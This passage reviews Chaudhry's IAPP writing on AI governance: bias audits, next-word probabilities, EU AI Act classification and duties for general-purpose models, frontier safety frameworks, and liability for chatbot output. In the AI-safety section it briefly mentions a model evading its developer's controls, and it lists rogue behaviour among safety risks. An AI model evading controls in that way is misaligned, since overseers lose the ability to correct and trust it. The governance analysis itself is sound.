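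Her best example concerns hidden bias in an algorithm that decides which children a prestigious school admits. Its developers have removed race from the data, yet it keeps rejecting children from racial minorities. It may be relying on postal codes or parents' income, which are related to race. Chaudhry recommends audits, but an auditor would need the race data the developers removed to compare admission rates between racial groups. She does not address this difficulty in the article, though the IAPP returned to it in 2024.

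Chaudhry's controls for output are weaker. She mentions a US lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Labeling the output would not have helped, since the lawyer knew where the text came from. She warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, but offers no specific control for it.

Chaudhry also thinks it "unlikely, if not impossible" that the world could pause AI while governance catches up, because organisations are adopting it so quickly. Her argument is only about whether a pause is feasible, and it is stronger against a general halt than against a pause in training the most powerful models, which only a few companies build. Her practical conclusion that companies can start audits, impact assessments and staff training before legislators act doesn't depend on this argument.

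The article contains one mathematical mistake. To show how a chatbot chooses its next word, Chaudhry lists four ways to continue "IAPP is based in" and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 2.3, but the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1 because the model picks only one next word. If these were the only four options, the "normal" column below would be a possible correction.

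| Next word | Low temperature (0.5) | Normal (1) | High temperature (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Belgium | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| USA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Brussels | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Temperature controls how random the choice of word is. To apply a temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and divides the results by their sum. A higher temperature gives less likely words a better chance. Chaudhry is right that this randomness is why the same prompt can produce different answers, and the mistake does not affect her argument about governance.

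### From risk to law to control

The *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, which Chaudhry wrote with colleagues at the IAPP and FTI Consulting, turns the same approach into tasks for a company. At the enterprise level, it decides who is responsible for AI risk and writes its policies. For each product, it assesses the likely impact and documents how the system works. Once a system is in use, staff monitor its performance and follow a plan for handling incidents.

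The report covers seven challenges: data, privacy, transparency, bias, security, safety and copyright. The bias chapter seems closest to Chaudhry's earlier work. It links to her 2023 article and her 2021 paper on Pakistan, and has its own version of the postal-code example. This suggests she helped write it, but the report does not credit individual chapters.

The example concerns a lender, and a reader can follow it from risk to control:

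1. **Risk.** A loan algorithm gives too much weight to certain zip codes and rejects more applicants from some racial or ethnic groups. If it goes on learning from its own decisions, the bias can reinforce itself.
2. **Law.** The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to lending decisions whether or not the lender uses AI. The remedies include compensation for victims and orders to stop the unlawful conduct.
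3. **Control.** The lender decides what fairness means for this system and then tests for it. In recruitment, for instance, fairness could mean shortlisting equal numbers of men and women, or choosing the strongest CVs regardless of gender. A system may pass one of these tests and fail the other.

The IAPP and FTI acknowledge that companies often need personal information to test for bias, but that privacy law requires them to collect as little as possible. For missing sensitive data, they suggest asking people for it with their consent, creating proxies for it, or buying it from data brokers. Buying it looks the least promising, because they warn that brokers' data may be inaccurate or incomplete. The chapter also doesn't explain how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so a company would still need legal or statistical advice.

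Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, for example, used facial recognition to deter theft without assessing the system's accuracy or bias. The system produced thousands of false matches, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were more likely to suffer harm. In December 2023 the FTC barred Rite Aid from using the technology for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any models built from them.

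### The report's advice on AI safety

The IAPP and FTI write that AI safety has no settled definition. For some people it means preventing an advanced AI from threatening humanity's existence, and for others, reducing misinformation and deepfakes. The IAPP's summary sheet lists four kinds of safety risk: alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals people intend), security, malicious use and rogue behaviour.

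The report's controls are better suited to misuse and harmful output than to rogue behaviour. They include careful instructions to the model, channels for user complaints, internal safety policies, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A user can report an offensive answer but would probably not notice a model evading its developer's controls. Complaint channels were also rare. A 2023 study by the company Trustible found that only three of 100 randomly chosen organisations had an appeals process for individuals.

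One suggestion, SafeLife, does concern how AI agents behave. This test environment from the non-profit Partnership on AI measures whether an agent can complete a task without damaging its surroundings. But it is a research benchmark, so an ordinary company buying a chatbot would have little use for it.

The IAPP and FTI also discuss regulating computing power, which is easier to measure and control than software because only a few companies make the chips. US Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

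### Sorting AI under the EU AI Act

Chaudhry co-wrote two articles on the Act in 2024 for an IAPP series. The Act is risk-based, so duties grow with the harm a use of AI could cause. Ustaran and Chaudhry (2024) explain in *Understanding and assessing risk* that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In practice, a company mostly checks whether its system or its use of AI falls into a category that legislators have defined, and rarely has to calculate probability or severity.

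Some uses are banned, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work or school. A system is high-risk if it meets either of two tests:

- It is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law covers and that needs an independent assessment before sale.
- Its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

A system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. Software that files job applications by date might qualify, for example. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, such as software that scores applicants' personalities.

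The categories also overlap. A chatbot that deals with the public must meet transparency duties, and if its use is high-risk, it must also meet the high-risk duties. Ustaran and Chaudhry predicted that working out which duties apply would be almost as hard as complying with them. Legislators have since delayed the high-risk rules, but a company still has to classify its systems.

### Duties for general-purpose AI models

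General-purpose AI models do not fit easily into categories based on use, so legislators gave them a separate chapter. In *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, Lee and Chaudhry (2024) first distinguish a model from a system. A model is the trained program, while a system adds whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window. A self-driving car, for example, is a system that may contain separate models for steering and braking.

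The chapter sets legal duties for developers, which the Act calls "providers". Providers have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Developer | Duties |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
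| Developers outside the EU | Also appoint a representative in the EU |
| Models with systemic risk | Also test the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from cyberattacks |

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and ordinarily from appointing a representative, unless their models pose systemic risk.

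The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Lee and Chaudhry explain that the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Ustaran and Chaudhry's statement that systemic risk depends on computing power is therefore too simple.

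Lee and Chaudhry compare the threshold with the human brain, which they put at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations, without saying over what period. They call the comparison crude. Such estimates are normally per second, whereas the Act counts all the operations used in training. At those rates, a brain would take roughly three to 32 years to reach the threshold.

The timetable in the article has not changed. *General-purpose AI models*, by Mätzler and Jokic, reports that the Commission confirmed the start date of 2 August 2025 despite pressure from industry. Developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice that helps developers show compliance came out late, on 10 July 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Compliance Deadline of August 2, 2025 Looming* (2025). That left just over three weeks before the duties began.

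The IAPP left these same duties out of the EU row in its January 2026 tracker, so Chaudhry's older article is the better guide to them. The questions in the article's closing checklist include whether the product is a model or a system, and whether the organisation is its developer. Most companies only use other companies' models and can skip the rest of the list, though they still need to check the rules for systems.

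### Comparing companies' safety frameworks with standards

Companies that build the most capable models also write their own rules, known as frontier safety frameworks. These set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. Chaudhry, then at the AI Standards Hub, is one of the memo's 23 authors.

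Their most important criticism is that AI companies rarely explain how a capability threshold relates to the likelihood or severity of harm. Aviation has a numerical limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while AI companies mostly give verbal descriptions of the disasters they want to avoid. This makes it hard to tell whether two thresholds represent the same level of risk, even within one company.

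Aviation's limit is only a partial model for AI. Aviation engineers can draw on decades of flight data, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophic AI accidents, and a precise figure might create false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues ask companies to justify their thresholds, link them to severity and likelihood, and explain how they deal with uncertainty, but do not insist that the thresholds be numerical.

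In other respects the companies are ahead of the standards. Anthropic and Microsoft use preliminary tests to decide when a model needs a fuller evaluation, and several frameworks provide for outside experts or incident reports. General risk management standards rarely include such measures. The memo recommends that future standards combine these with stricter basic practice:

- Make top management responsible for risk, with a separate body to oversee it.
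- Look for new risks as well as those already on the company's list.
- Decide in advance which results would stop development or release.
- Assess the risk both before and after adding safeguards.

The comparison covers what companies publish, not how well they follow it, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that some of the missing reasoning may exist internally. Publication matters more as legislators begin to use the frameworks to hold companies to account. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this trend and goes further than the memo by assessing 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria.

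### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes?

When controls fail, an injured person may sue. Online intermediaries, which carry or host content made by others, have long had legal protection against many such claims. In *AI and digital governance*, a three-part series for the IAPP in 2024, Chaudhry examined whether this protection extends to generative AI.

| Law | Protection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
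| Section 230 (US, 1996) | No liability as publisher of content that someone else provides; protection for good-faith moderation | Does not affect criminal or intellectual property law, among others |
| Section 512 (US, 1998) | Limited liability for users' copyright infringement | The service must meet conditions such as responding to copyright owners' notices |
| e-Commerce Directive (EU, 2000) | Covers services that transmit, cache or host content | A host must remove illegal content once it knows about it |
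| Digital Services Act (EU, 2022) | Keeps the protections for these services | Adds new duties |

Under Section 230, the main question is who provided the content. The user writes the prompt, but the model generates the answer. Chaudhry concludes that the result will probably depend on the particular tool. The law's wording seems to favour the person suing, because it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as its provider. A developer might have a better defence if its chatbot only quoted an accusation from someone else's web page than if it generated a false one.

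Section 512 also looks like a poor fit. A copyright owner can ask a video site to remove a particular upload, but a chatbot may generate an infringing passage for one user and never host it publicly. Pliauškaitė and Chaudhry point out in the third part of the series that European legislators did not draft the Digital Services Act with generative AI in mind.

In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a victim of the 2015 Paris attacks argued before the US Supreme Court that YouTube's algorithms had recommended videos by the Islamic State group. The court did not decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations because it found that the family had no viable claim against Google.

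Chaudhry also discussed radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI and noted that Section 230 had not been invoked. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement, but Walters could not show that the journalist believed it. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. He could not do so, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025).

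The ruling is a weak precedent for other AI companies. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers Walters's case so poor that it offers only limited guidance. A private person whose employer believed a false answer would have a stronger claim. However, the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors, and Goldman notes that if such warnings are enough, similar lawsuits are unlikely to succeed.

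In the second part of her series, Chaudhry explained that courts had read Section 230 broadly and dismissed cases early. A more recent decision weakens the law. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge refuses it Section 230 protection. The court treated the law as a defence against liability rather than a right to avoid being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) strongly criticises this reading, and Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services will face longer and more expensive lawsuits. Judges can still dismiss weak cases early, but a company that loses at that stage may have to go through a trial before it can appeal.

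The case concerned social media, not AI, but if courts extended Section 230 to chatbots, AI developers in the Ninth Circuit would face the same limit on appeals.

Developers also have defences that do not depend on who wrote the content. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
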